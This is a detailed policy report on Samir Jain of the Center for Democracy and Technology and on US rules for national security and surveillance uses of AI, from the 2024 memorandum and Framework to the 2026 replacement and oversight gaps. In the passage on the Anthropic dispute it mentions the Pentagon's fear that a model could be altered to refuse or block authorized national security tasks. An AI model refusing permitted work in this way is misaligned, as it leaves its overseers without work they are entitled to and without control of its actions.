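# Samir Jain on national security, surveillance and law enforcement uses of AI

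## Samir Jain's background and the two sets of US rules for government AI

Samir Jain is a US technology lawyer and the Vice President of Policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington. He worked on cybersecurity at the White House and the Justice Department under President Obama, and he has been a partner at two large law firms. At CDT, he and the chief executive manage the policy teams, whose work includes arguing for limits on the government's use of artificial intelligence (AI) in intelligence, defense, surveillance and policing.

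Since 2024 the US government has had two sets of rules for its own AI. One covers ordinary federal work, such as loans, benefits and most law enforcement. The other covers national security systems, meaning computer systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons and similar missions, or that hold classified information. Which set applies to a system affects, among other things, the safeguards the agency must provide and how much the public can learn about them.

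### Career

Jain studied at Stanford and Harvard Law School and started out as a communications lawyer. According to *Samir Jain*, a profile from the International Institute of Communications, a policy forum for the communications industry, his work then ranged from net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike) to electronic surveillance. He played a lead role in litigating *Zeran v. America Online*, which established that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what other people post.

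He then held two posts in the Obama administration. He was Associate Deputy Attorney General, part of the Justice Department's leadership, and Senior Director for Cybersecurity Policy on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy among agencies. In these jobs he managed responses to major cyber incidents, coordinated legislation on cybercrime and privacy, and led the team that dealt with other countries on matters such as law enforcement cooperation and the use of hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property.

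Encryption and electronic surveillance are the parts of this work closest to the later debates about AI. Encryption policy concerns whether investigators should be able to read scrambled messages and locked phones, and whether companies must help them. Surveillance policy concerns when an agency may intercept or collect communications. Jain coordinated policy in both areas, according to FOSI's *Samir Jain*, a short biography from the Family Online Safety Institute. Neither profile gives the positions he argued for inside the government, so his service there doesn't show where he stood on either issue.

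According to the IIC profile, Jain was "a primary architect" of the directive on cyber incident coordination, which President Obama issued in July 2016. The directive divided the federal response to a cyberattack among three lead agencies. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, investigates the attackers. The Department of Homeland Security helps the victim protect and repair its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies the intelligence.

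Jain also had a key role in developing an executive order on sanctions for cyberattacks. The profile doesn't give the order's number, but the description fits Executive Order 13694 of April 1, 2015, which allowed the Treasury to freeze the US property of people responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad. Neither this order nor the 2016 directive concerns AI. In 2023, without Jain's involvement, President Biden relied on the national emergency that Obama had declared in the sanctions order when he directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule for US cloud companies. The rule would require them to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks.

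Jain's biographies list his own work on AI under private practice. As a law firm partner, he advised on the regulation of new technologies, including AI. He was a partner at WilmerHale and, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) biography *Samir Jain*, at Jones Day after his government service. At CDT, he was Director of Policy, the title still listed in American University Washington College of Law's *Samir Jain*, before he became Vice President.

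Jain is a former National Security Council official, but he does not draw on that experience in either of two long texts on AI and privacy that he prepared for Congress. *Statement of Samir Jain* (2023) was for a Senate forum on AI, and *Testimony of Samir C. Jain* (2024) was for a House subcommittee. In both he introduces himself by his CDT title and leaves out his government posts.

The omission is most noticeable in his House testimony, where he does argue from national security. He calls a federal privacy law "a national security and foreign policy imperative", arguing that hostile countries can buy detailed information about Americans from data brokers (companies that trade in personal data) and train AI models on it. He bases the argument on how the data market works and cites nothing from his time in government.

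He also gave a radio interview about Biden's executive order on AI. The summary in Harris's *Biden Executive Order Proposes Government Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the interview's subject as "his group's view" of the order and doesn't mention his career. His years in government make him familiar with how the executive branch writes security policy, but these texts don't establish whether that experience shaped his views on AI.

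### CDT and who speaks for it

CDT was founded in 1994. Jain described it to the Senate as a nonprofit, nonpartisan organization working to protect "civil rights, civil liberties and democratic values in the digital age". Its staff try to influence law and policy by publishing research, testifying before Congress and pressing agencies and companies to change what they do.

CDT's website lists government surveillance and AI policy as separate areas of focus, along with others such as free expression, elections, and privacy and data. AI in surveillance falls under the first two, and several people at CDT speak and write about it. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist, and other colleagues write much of the organization's work on the subject. The chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, also speaks for CDT in Congress. In March 2023 she testified before the same House subcommittee that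 heard Jain a year later (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

A CDT position is therefore not automatically a statement by Jain. In his House testimony, for example, Jain told the subcommittee that data brokers sell information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and that the agencies thereby evade the warrant or other legal process they would need to collect it themselves. His footnote cites research by Carey Shenkman, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Greg Nojeim and Dhanaraj Thakur in the 2021 CDT report *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars*, but the wording of the claim to Congress is his own.

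A few lines later he writes that "we urge Congress" to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to stop agencies from buying data instead of getting the legal process they need. Jain wrote that sentence, and it is also CDT's position. The 2021 report is CDT's position too, and as head of policy Jain shapes and oversees the agenda that such work belongs to. He probably agrees with most of the report, but quoting it as his own view would credit him with sentences that four other people wrote.

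### Executive Order 14110 and the national security exception

The division between the two sets of rules goes back to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's order dealt with AI across the economy, from the safety testing of large models to hiring and patents, and one of its eight principles concerned the risks of the government's own use. It defined AI broadly as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, which includes facial recognition and crime-forecasting software as well as chatbots.

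For ordinary federal AI, Biden assigned the job of writing detailed rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies run. OMB had 150 days. Its guidance had to make each agency appoint a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, and it had to set safeguards for any use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. Biden's order listed the safeguards that OMB should include where appropriate:

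- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of the data;
- checking for discrimination and reducing it;
- giving notice that AI is in use;
- monitoring the system after it goes into service;
- offering human review and a remedy to people who receive an adverse decision.

OMB also had to name particular uses that agencies should presume to affect rights or safety, and to require public reporting on compliance.

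OMB issued its guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on March 28, 2024, the 150th day. OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), addressed the document, known as M-24-10, to the heads of executive departments and agencies.

None of this applied to AI that was part of a national security system. Section 10.1(i) of the order excluded such AI from the OMB guidance, and Section 4.8 left it to a separate memorandum. The president's national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy had 270 days to oversee the drafting and submit a proposed memorandum to the president. The memorandum had to set risk-management practices for national security uses that might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons" (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people. It also had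 to address how adversaries might use AI against the United States.

Biden's instructions for this second set of rules were much looser. Section 4.8 has no counterpart to the list of safeguards that OMB received for ordinary agencies. It does not mention public consultation, notice to the people affected, remedies or public reporting. The nature of the work explains some of these omissions, since an intelligence agency cannot notify a foreign target that software has flagged his messages. Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out checks on data quality or discrimination, which an agency can carry out without publishing anything. Section 4.8 left the drafters to decide whether to add such checks.

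Biden issued the memorandum on October 24, 2024, fulfilling Section 4.8, as the law firm Covington & Burling explained in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A companion document, the Framework, contained the detailed rules for agencies.

### What counts as a national security system

Executive Order 14110 takes its definition of "national security system" from a federal statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). The statute covers information systems used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organization on its behalf. Such a system can qualify in two ways.

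The first way a system can qualify is by purpose, if its use involves intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking for national security, the command and control of military forces, or equipment that is integral to a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission, although routine administrative software, such as a payroll program, does not meet that last test. The second way is by content, if the procedures for protecting classified information apply to the system at all times.

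Software that an intelligence agency uses to sort intercepted foreign messages is clearly a national security system. A tool for sorting loan applications at the Small Business Administration (SBA) would just as clearly be ordinary federal AI. The SBA accordingly published a plan for following the OMB rules, its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024).

Which rules apply depends on the system and its use, so a single agency can be subject to both sets. The FBI, for example, investigates ordinary crimes and also hunts foreign spies. The OMB rules would normally govern an unclassified program that its agents used to search for a bank robber's face, while the national security rules would govern a classified system for tracking foreign intelligence officers. The government has some control over which rules apply because officials decide what to classify. Both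 sets bind only federal agencies, so they don't cover state and local police departments.

The Trump administration has since withdrawn both documents that governed ordinary federal AI. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 and signed his own AI order, Executive Order 14179, three days later. In April 2025, OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21, which still directs agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". Biden's national security memorandum, a separate presidential document, remained in force until June 2026.

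## The 2024 rules for national security AI, CDT's response and the 2026 replacement

President Biden's memorandum of October 24, 2024 (NSM-25) was largely a plan for getting more AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House (2024) expected shared general-purpose systems to take over many jobs then done by agencies' separate custom-built tools. The memorandum's drafters took direct inspiration from earlier strategy papers such as NSC-68, which in 1950 called for a massive arms buildup, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

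The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set the limits, which applied to uses of AI rather than products. An analyst could use a language model to summarize foreign newspapers with few formalities, but an agency had to follow a dozen mandatory practices if it wanted the same model to help decide who may enter the country.

### How an agency sorted a proposed use

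An agency first had to determine whether the AI was part of a national security system and therefore covered by the Framework. The Framework applied to both new and existing AI, but mostly exempted basic research and controlled testing.

The agency then checked the proposed use against a list of bans. The White House prohibited agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of the following:

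- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights such as free speech and assembly;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or a similar trait;
- detect a person's emotional state, except for a "lawful and justified reason";
- infer traits such as religion, race or political identity from biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face scan) alone;
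- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry into the United States;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

If no ban applied, the agency had to decide whether the use was high-impact. The definition covered AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to security, rights, safety or democratic values. To make this easier to apply, the White House listed activities that it presumed to be high-impact whenever AI controlled or "significantly influences" the outcome. They included:

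- tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other security threat;
- handling dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear materials;
- running malicious software that could spread without human oversight.

The presumption also covered the uses on OMB's list for ordinary agencies, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

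Another category covered AI that served as a significant basis for decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring, promotion, dismissal or a medical diagnosis. Uses outside these categories were exempt from the extra duties, although the White House encouraged agencies to apply them anyway.

For high-impact and personnel uses, agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following the minimum practices. They had to:

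- write an assessment of the system's purpose, benefits, possible failures and data quality;
- test the system in realistic conditions;
- obtain an evaluation, where practicable, from reviewers who had not helped to develop it;
- look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and reduce them;
- train the operators and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it;
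- make identifiable people accountable for decisions, and send the riskiest uses to senior leaders for approval;
- give staff a protected way to report misuse;
- keep monitoring the system and reviewing its risks after launch.

Under some of these practices, an agency was not supposed to use an AI system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, or if testing did not show that it worked as intended. However, the agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time.

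### A traveler-screening tool under the Framework

Suppose Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, wants software that gives every arriving passenger a risk score and sends those with high scores to a second interview. CBP already uses a similar program for roads. It analyzes drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search, according to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing with a joint brief attached.

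If the passenger software ran on a classified system, the Framework would apply and several of its bans would restrict the design. CBP could not set out to flag passengers solely because they had attended a protest, or have the software guess their religion from a passport photo alone. It also could not let the software refuse anyone entry. The software in this example complies with that last ban because it only recommends an interview and an officer decides.

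The software would very likely be high-impact, because it helps classify people as security threats and the result can affect whether they enter the country. CBP itself would make the initial judgment, and it could try to avoid that label by arguing that the score is only one factor among many and does not "significantly" influence the outcome. That argument would be hard to believe if officers interviewed nearly everyone the software flagged and hardly anyone else.

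The risk assessment would then have to show that the software worked better than alternatives such as interviewing passengers at random or on an officer's hunch. This is difficult to show. Suppose ten of a million passengers are real threats, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,100 flagged passengers would be a threat. An officer who knew only that the software caught 90% of threats might treat every flagged passenger as dangerous. The training on automation bias was meant to prevent that mistake.

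CBP would also have to compare false alarm rates across demographic groups. If the software wrongly flagged 3% of one ethnic group and 0.5% of another, the agency would have to look for the cause and reduce the disparity. The White House did not set a maximum acceptable gap. After launch, CBP would have to keep checking the results, since smugglers change their routes and old patterns may stop being useful.

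The procedure would do very little for the passenger directly. The Framework added notice for federal employees when AI had informed an adverse employment decision and, where practicable, a way to dispute it. The minimum practices had no such provision for a traveler who missed a connecting flight because of a false alarm, and the Framework created no rights enforceable in court.

### The expert markup and the wording of the bans

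In January 2025 Jain was one of ten contributors to a line-by-line commentary on the memorandum, organized by the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also contributed. The summary in *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, from the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), praises the emphasis on responsible use, the risk management practices and the requirement for unclassified reports. It criticizes key terms such as "national security systems" as too broad and some of the bans as narrowly drafted, and calls for better staff training and guidance on automation bias and deliberate misuse.

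The summary pools the ten experts' views without attributing them to individuals. Jain may have raised any of these points or none, so they are evidence of the group's views, not of his own.

The wording of the bans supports the criticism, because all of them depended on an agency's "intent or purpose". If CBP designed its software to catch smugglers and it flagged one ethnic group far more often than others, the agency would not have broken the ban on discrimination, because it never intended that result. The minimum practices would still require CBP to look for the bias and reduce it, but the screening could continue in the meantime.

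The word "solely" left another gap in the ban. An agency could not track people based solely on their attendance at a protest, but it could argue that the ban did not cover a system that also considered their foreign travel.

Two other bans covered only what an agency did "unlawfully", so if existing law allowed officers to consider a trait, these bans allowed software to consider it too. The exception for emotion detection was even looser. Its only example was supporting the health of consenting government staff, but the words "such as" allowed for other uses. An agency could have argued that scanning airport lines for nervous faces was lawful and justified by the need to protect aircraft.

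This drafting is defensible. A ban on every use of AI with an unequal effect would have prohibited many useful tools, and the 2024 rules instead addressed unintended harm through testing and bias checks. Some of the bans also covered conduct that might otherwise have been legal. For instance, the ban on AI making final immigration decisions had no exception for lawful decisions, although an officer could have complied by approving every AI recommendation without reading it.

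Some experts thought the rules were sound overall. One contributor to reactions collected by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found it hard not to be skeptical of any claim that security agencies would use AI responsibly. But the contributor wrote that the documents "go a lot further" in protecting people than the law strictly required, and welcomed their similarity to OMB's rules. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, also gave the administration credit.

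Others worried about the burden of the rules. *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, from R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, urged careful scrutiny of the documents to ensure they did not unduly restrict security uses. In *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, Brandon Pugh, one of the institute's policy directors, welcomed the push for both defensive and offensive uses and called it timely because adversaries increasingly wanted to surpass the United States. Realistic tests and independent evaluations take time, but the Framework answers much of this concern by allowing a waiver when a practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

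### The Anthropic dispute and CDT's brief

The next major argument over these limits was about a contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the use of Claude in Pentagon work, and Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) applauded the ruling in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, 2026, an appeals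 court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

CDT supported Anthropic in the Washington case, filing a joint brief with the ACLU on March 16, 2026. Ashley Gorski of the ACLU signed the brief, which lists Jain and his CDT colleagues Jake Laperruque and Greg Nojeim as counsel. It covers only surveillance and expressly does not address autonomous weapons.

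ACLU and CDT object to the Pentagon's demand that companies allow "any lawful use" of their products. They argue that the phrase is a poor safeguard because so much intrusive surveillance is already legal. For example, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they demand certain data from communications companies, but it doesn't cover purchases from data brokers. The two groups point out that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones in the United States, and that its analysts need only internal approval to search it.

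AI makes such data much more revealing. A purchased file may show the movements of thousands of phones without their owners' names. Software can identify the owners and combine their movements with their web browsing and social media posts to show where they worship and whom they meet. If every step is legal, the whole operation is allowed under a contract that permits any lawful use.

The ACLU and CDT also argue that the government interprets "lawful" too broadly. Their best-known example is the law that let investigators obtain business records "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. The government secretly interpreted "relevant" to include records of virtually every phone call in the country, on the theory that a few might later be useful. The groups expect officials to make similar claims for AI, since software that finds hidden patterns gives an agency a reason to collect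 everything.

The example is well documented, and the gap in the 1986 law is real. The brief's case for relying on companies to set the limits is weaker. ACLU and CDT acknowledge in a footnote that Anthropic reportedly did not object to its tools being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages. A company may also interfere with work the government considers legitimate. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorized national security functions. EFF, which supported the company in court, thinks people's privacy should not depend on contract talks between the military and an AI company, and wants Congress to legislate.

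The brief doesn't cite the Framework, although the Framework was still in force when CDT filed the brief. The Framework would not have settled the dispute, because none of its bans covered mass surveillance as such. An agency could have analyzed purchased location data on millions of Americans, though it would have had to follow the minimum practices if the use was high-impact.

### The 2026 memorandum

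President Trump replaced the 2024 rules on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the Framework. Trump argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", allowed dangerous dependence on single vendors and made it hard for troops to get the most advanced technology. He adds that rival countries were meanwhile deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The memorandum doesn't identify any project that the Framework delayed, so it is hard to judge how much of the problem came from the safeguards.

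Trump replaced the list of bans with a requirement that the security agencies not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must also respect the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance ban is weak for the same reason as the "unlawfully" clauses of 2024: it forbids what the law already forbids. CDT's objection to "any lawful use" would apply to it too, although the brief came out almost three months before the memorandum.

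The contract clause reflects the Anthropic dispute, although Trump doesn't name the company. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with this requirement or the memorandum's other policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, including its work as a subcontractor. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year.

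The wording most clearly covers technical control, such as a model that refuses certain tasks or a supplier that can switch it off. It is less clear whether a company would violate it merely by asking for limits during negotiations. In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the government to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements.

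Trump also gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered annual reviews of it. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The new instructions call for AI that respects the chain of command but don't specify whether the update should loosen or tighten that requirement. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI.

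Opinions of the memorandum differ widely. Giovanni Rocco welcomed it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as more cautious than the administration's approach in 2025. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's analysis, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, accountability now rests with the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

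The sharpest criticism comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, EPIC argues that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little information on how to protect them, whereas the Framework set out concrete steps. This is a fair description of the text. Trump calls for rigorous testing, but he withdrew the high-impact category, the bias checks and the required risk assessments without putting equivalents in the memorandum itself.

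EPIC published its criticism on June 9, however, and Trump had ordered a new policy on the governance of AI in national security systems by September 3. He assigned it to OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. The White House told them to match M-25-21, OMB's current rules for ordinary agencies, "to the extent appropriate." Those rules have their own high-impact category, with testing before use and impact assessments, so a policy that followed them closely would restore much of what the Framework had required. But the drafters could also use that qualifier to leave those safeguards out.

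## Oversight and transparency when AI uses are classified

Safeguards for national security AI depend on someone checking that agencies follow them, but hardly anyone outside the government can check a classified system. If a secret program scores a traveler as a threat, he knows only that an officer pulled him aside. He cannot dispute a score he doesn't know about, and if he sues, the government may argue that the case would expose secrets. According to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, people in his position rarely receive notice or a remedy, and the remedies that exist often don't work. Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of EFF that secrecy also prevents plaintiffs and outside reviewers from seeing the training data or learning how these systems are used.

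When AI uses are classified, oversight falls to officials with security clearances. Inspectors general investigate abuses in their own agencies, and privacy officers advise agency heads. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programs, and committees in Congress hold closed hearings. All of them need information from the agencies they oversee, since a committee, for example, cannot ask about a program it doesn't know exists.

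### The reporting duties in the 2024 Framework

The Framework required each agency to prepare an annual inventory of its high-impact uses of AI, describing each use's purpose, benefits and risks and how the agency managed those risks. Agencies sent their inventories to the White House national security adviser. FedScoop, a government technology news site, described the Framework as largely a companion to the existing process for other federal AI, but national security agencies, unlike other agencies, did not have to publish their inventories.

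The public could see only much vaguer information. An agency that added its own categories to the White House's lists of banned and high-impact uses had to publish them, except for any it placed in a classified annex. A reader might learn that an agency considered voice identification high-impact, but not whether the agency used it.

An agency could also keep a program out of the inventory by deciding that it wasn't high-impact, and the Framework assigned no outside body to look for omissions. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, raised a more basic problem in Just Security, writing that the public didn't know which programs came under the national security rules and which under OMB's.

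Waivers required more documentation. Before waiving a minimum practice, the agency's Chief AI Officer had to consult privacy officials or other relevant staff and justify the decision in writing. The officer then had three days to inform the department head and the national security adviser. Each waiver lasted one year, and the officer could renew it any number of times.

The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies as a group and other departments had to publish their total number of waivers each year and how many were active. The public would learn very little from those figures, since a dozen waivers might cover translation tools or terrorist watchlists. The Chief AI Officer also had conflicting duties, because the White House expected this official both to enforce the rules and to advocate the benefits of AI and remove barriers to its use.

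Privacy and civil liberties officials, who reported directly to the agency head or the principal deputy, provided a separate check inside each agency. The White House suggested that they review misuse, make sure people could complain anonymously and pass their findings to senior leaders. It said only that these tasks "should be considered", so an agency could assign fewer of them.

Patel doubted that such offices would be effective. The Department of Homeland Security has two of them, and she wrote that they had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed their weak legal powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders. A complaints procedure also does little to help people who don't know that software has affected them.

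The oversight officials had to report on their AI work to the agency head at least once a year. They had to keep the report unclassified as far as practicable and release as much of it as secrecy rules allowed. They also had to explain the scope and justification of every waiver in their annual privacy reports, which could have given the public far more information than the totals. But the agencies decided what to withhold, and Patel recalled that earlier reports of this kind were often "sanitized" and short on detail.

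Ashley Deeks, a former National Security Council lawyer, objected that the 2024 memorandum didn't require agencies to report anything to Congress. The Framework partly addressed her objection by including the waivers in reports that a 2007 law already required for congressional committees and the PCLOB. Congress would therefore have received some information about waivers, but the Framework gave it no right to the full inventory.

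### What replaced them in 2026

President Trump ended these AI reporting duties when he rescinded the Framework. The 2007 law still requires the privacy offices to report, but the instruction to include AI waivers is gone.

The 2026 memorandum leaves compliance to commanders and agency heads. Its most specific reporting duty applies when an agency makes an exception to keep working with a company whose contracts it should have ended. The agency head must then inform two White House advisers in writing within 30 days. The memorandum contains no similar duty for an agency that skips a bias check.

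The new governance policy due in September 2026 had to include "implementation and reporting requirements", but Trump didn't specify what agencies should report or to whom. He also ordered a classified annex for sensitive issues. The policy could bring back inventories, since OMB's current rules for ordinary agencies still require them, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee that the public would see any.

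### CDT's demands

CDT had asked for stronger checks before the Framework existed. In May 2024, Jake Laperruque gave the House Homeland Security Committee seven principles for national security AI, including transparency and oversight (*Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, 2024). Two months later, CDT and eleven other organizations signed a letter to the White House about the coming memorandum. The Brennan Center, another signatory, published the letter. Three people also signed as individuals, but Jain was not one of them, so the letter's demands are CDT's.

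The signatories wanted:

- public information about which systems the memorandum covered, how agencies used AI in them and which safeguards applied;
- regular, substantive reports to congressional committees and the PCLOB;
- stronger privacy and civil rights offices, with access to the information they needed to assess AI tools;
- waivers only where strictly necessary and for a limited time;
- outside oversight, either by a PCLOB with wider jurisdiction and more resources or by an equivalent body.

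The signatories argued that security agencies should not be allowed to "grade [their] own homework on AI". The Framework put some limits on waivers but let each agency decide whether to grant them. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU pointed out that it didn't mention the PCLOB. Most of its reports went to officials who worked for the president.

Jain's own opinion of these provisions is harder to establish. The DFRLab summary of the experts' markup describes the role of privacy and civil liberties officials as welcome, but presents this only as the group's combined view.

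### Declassification and the national security label

The letter also called for declassification review, in which officials examine a classified document and release whatever no longer needs protection. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, which is not a CDT document, sets out a more detailed plan that shows how CDT's demand could work in practice.

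Under this plan, agencies would have to publish their AI inventories, impact assessments, effectiveness studies and legal memoranda for unclassified systems. For classified systems, they would have to review the same documents for release. If redactions left a document unreadable, the agency would write an unclassified summary. Agencies would also publish yearly reports with error rates and the number of people their systems affected.

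The plan would separately test whether a system belonged under the national security rules. An agency would have to record its reasons for calling something a national security system, and another office would review them: OMB for unclassified systems, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for classified intelligence systems, and the Pentagon for classified military ones. Any system that did not qualify would come under OMB's stricter and more public rules.

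The FBI's Threat Intake Processing System shows why the national security label matters. The FBI uses AI there to score tips from phone calls, social media and other sources, according to the Just Security plan, but the published privacy assessment doesn't mention AI. Tips can concern foreign spies or ordinary crimes. If the FBI called the whole system a national security system, it would have to show a reviewer that the system met the legal definition, and a few tips about terrorism might not be enough.

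The weakness of this plan is that its reviewers would not be fully independent. The Pentagon would be judging its own military systems, and the intelligence director's office would be judging agencies whose work it coordinates. A reviewer from outside the security agencies would be more independent, but would need clearance to see the systems.

### The case for secrecy

Some of the information these proposals would release could help the people agencies are trying to catch. If border officials published the travel patterns their software flags as suspicious, smugglers would choose different routes. Sometimes even the existence of a tool is worth hiding. A foreign intelligence officer who learned that cameras could identify him by his walk might avoid them.

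Another argument is that agencies already have enough supervision, because government lawyers review surveillance programs and the Constitution and federal statutes apply to classified work. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in his half of the analysis with Nguyen that holding commanders responsible for AI is consistent with what experts from both parties have recommended for years. But he says this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts the current White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

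The need for secrecy justifies withholding targets and technical details, but it is a poor reason to withhold everything. Officials already have to review significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on intelligence surveillance largely in secret, and release as much of them as practicable. The published opinions omit sensitive passages but often explain how a program works and which rules the agency broke. An agency could describe an AI system's legal basis and error rate in the same way.

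Internal legal review is a weaker safeguard when the government's interpretation of the law is secret. Government lawyers had approved the bulk collection of phone records that the ACLU and CDT criticized in their Anthropic brief. The public could contest the lawyers' interpretation only after learning of it.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The PCLOB was the obvious outside body to review AI programs. Its members can see classified material, and Patel noted in October 2024 that it was already examining national security AI within its remit. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

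On January 22, 2025, President Trump threatened to remove the board's Democratic members if they didn't resign by the next day. CDT warned that removing them would leave the board without the quorum it needed to start investigations and issue reports. CDT's chief executive, Givens, called the threat an "effort to shoot the watchdog". Trump removed the three Democrats later that month, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican.

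Williams gave a more optimistic account in a talk in early 2025. In October 2024 the board had adopted a policy that let its work continue with a single member, according to a summary on isoc.live, a site for recordings of internet policy events. Staff could still investigate, make recommendations and issue reports. Williams's example was a project the full board had already approved, on safeguards for US signals intelligence (the interception of communications).

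These accounts are partly compatible. Staff under one member can finish existing work, but their reports lack the authority of a bipartisan board. *Security Without a Blank Check*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the board as "gutted" and unable to issue new critical reports. Laperruque (2025), in a statement for a House Judiciary Committee hearing that April, stressed the importance of a strong, independent PCLOB.

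Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but in July an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal. Reinstating them would restore a quorum but would not give the board authority over all national security AI. Its mandate covers counterterrorism, so Congress would have to expand it to include, for example, software for finding foreign spies.

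### Section 702 and action by Congress

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The collection also picks up messages Americans exchange with those foreigners, and agencies can search the results for Americans' communications without a warrant.

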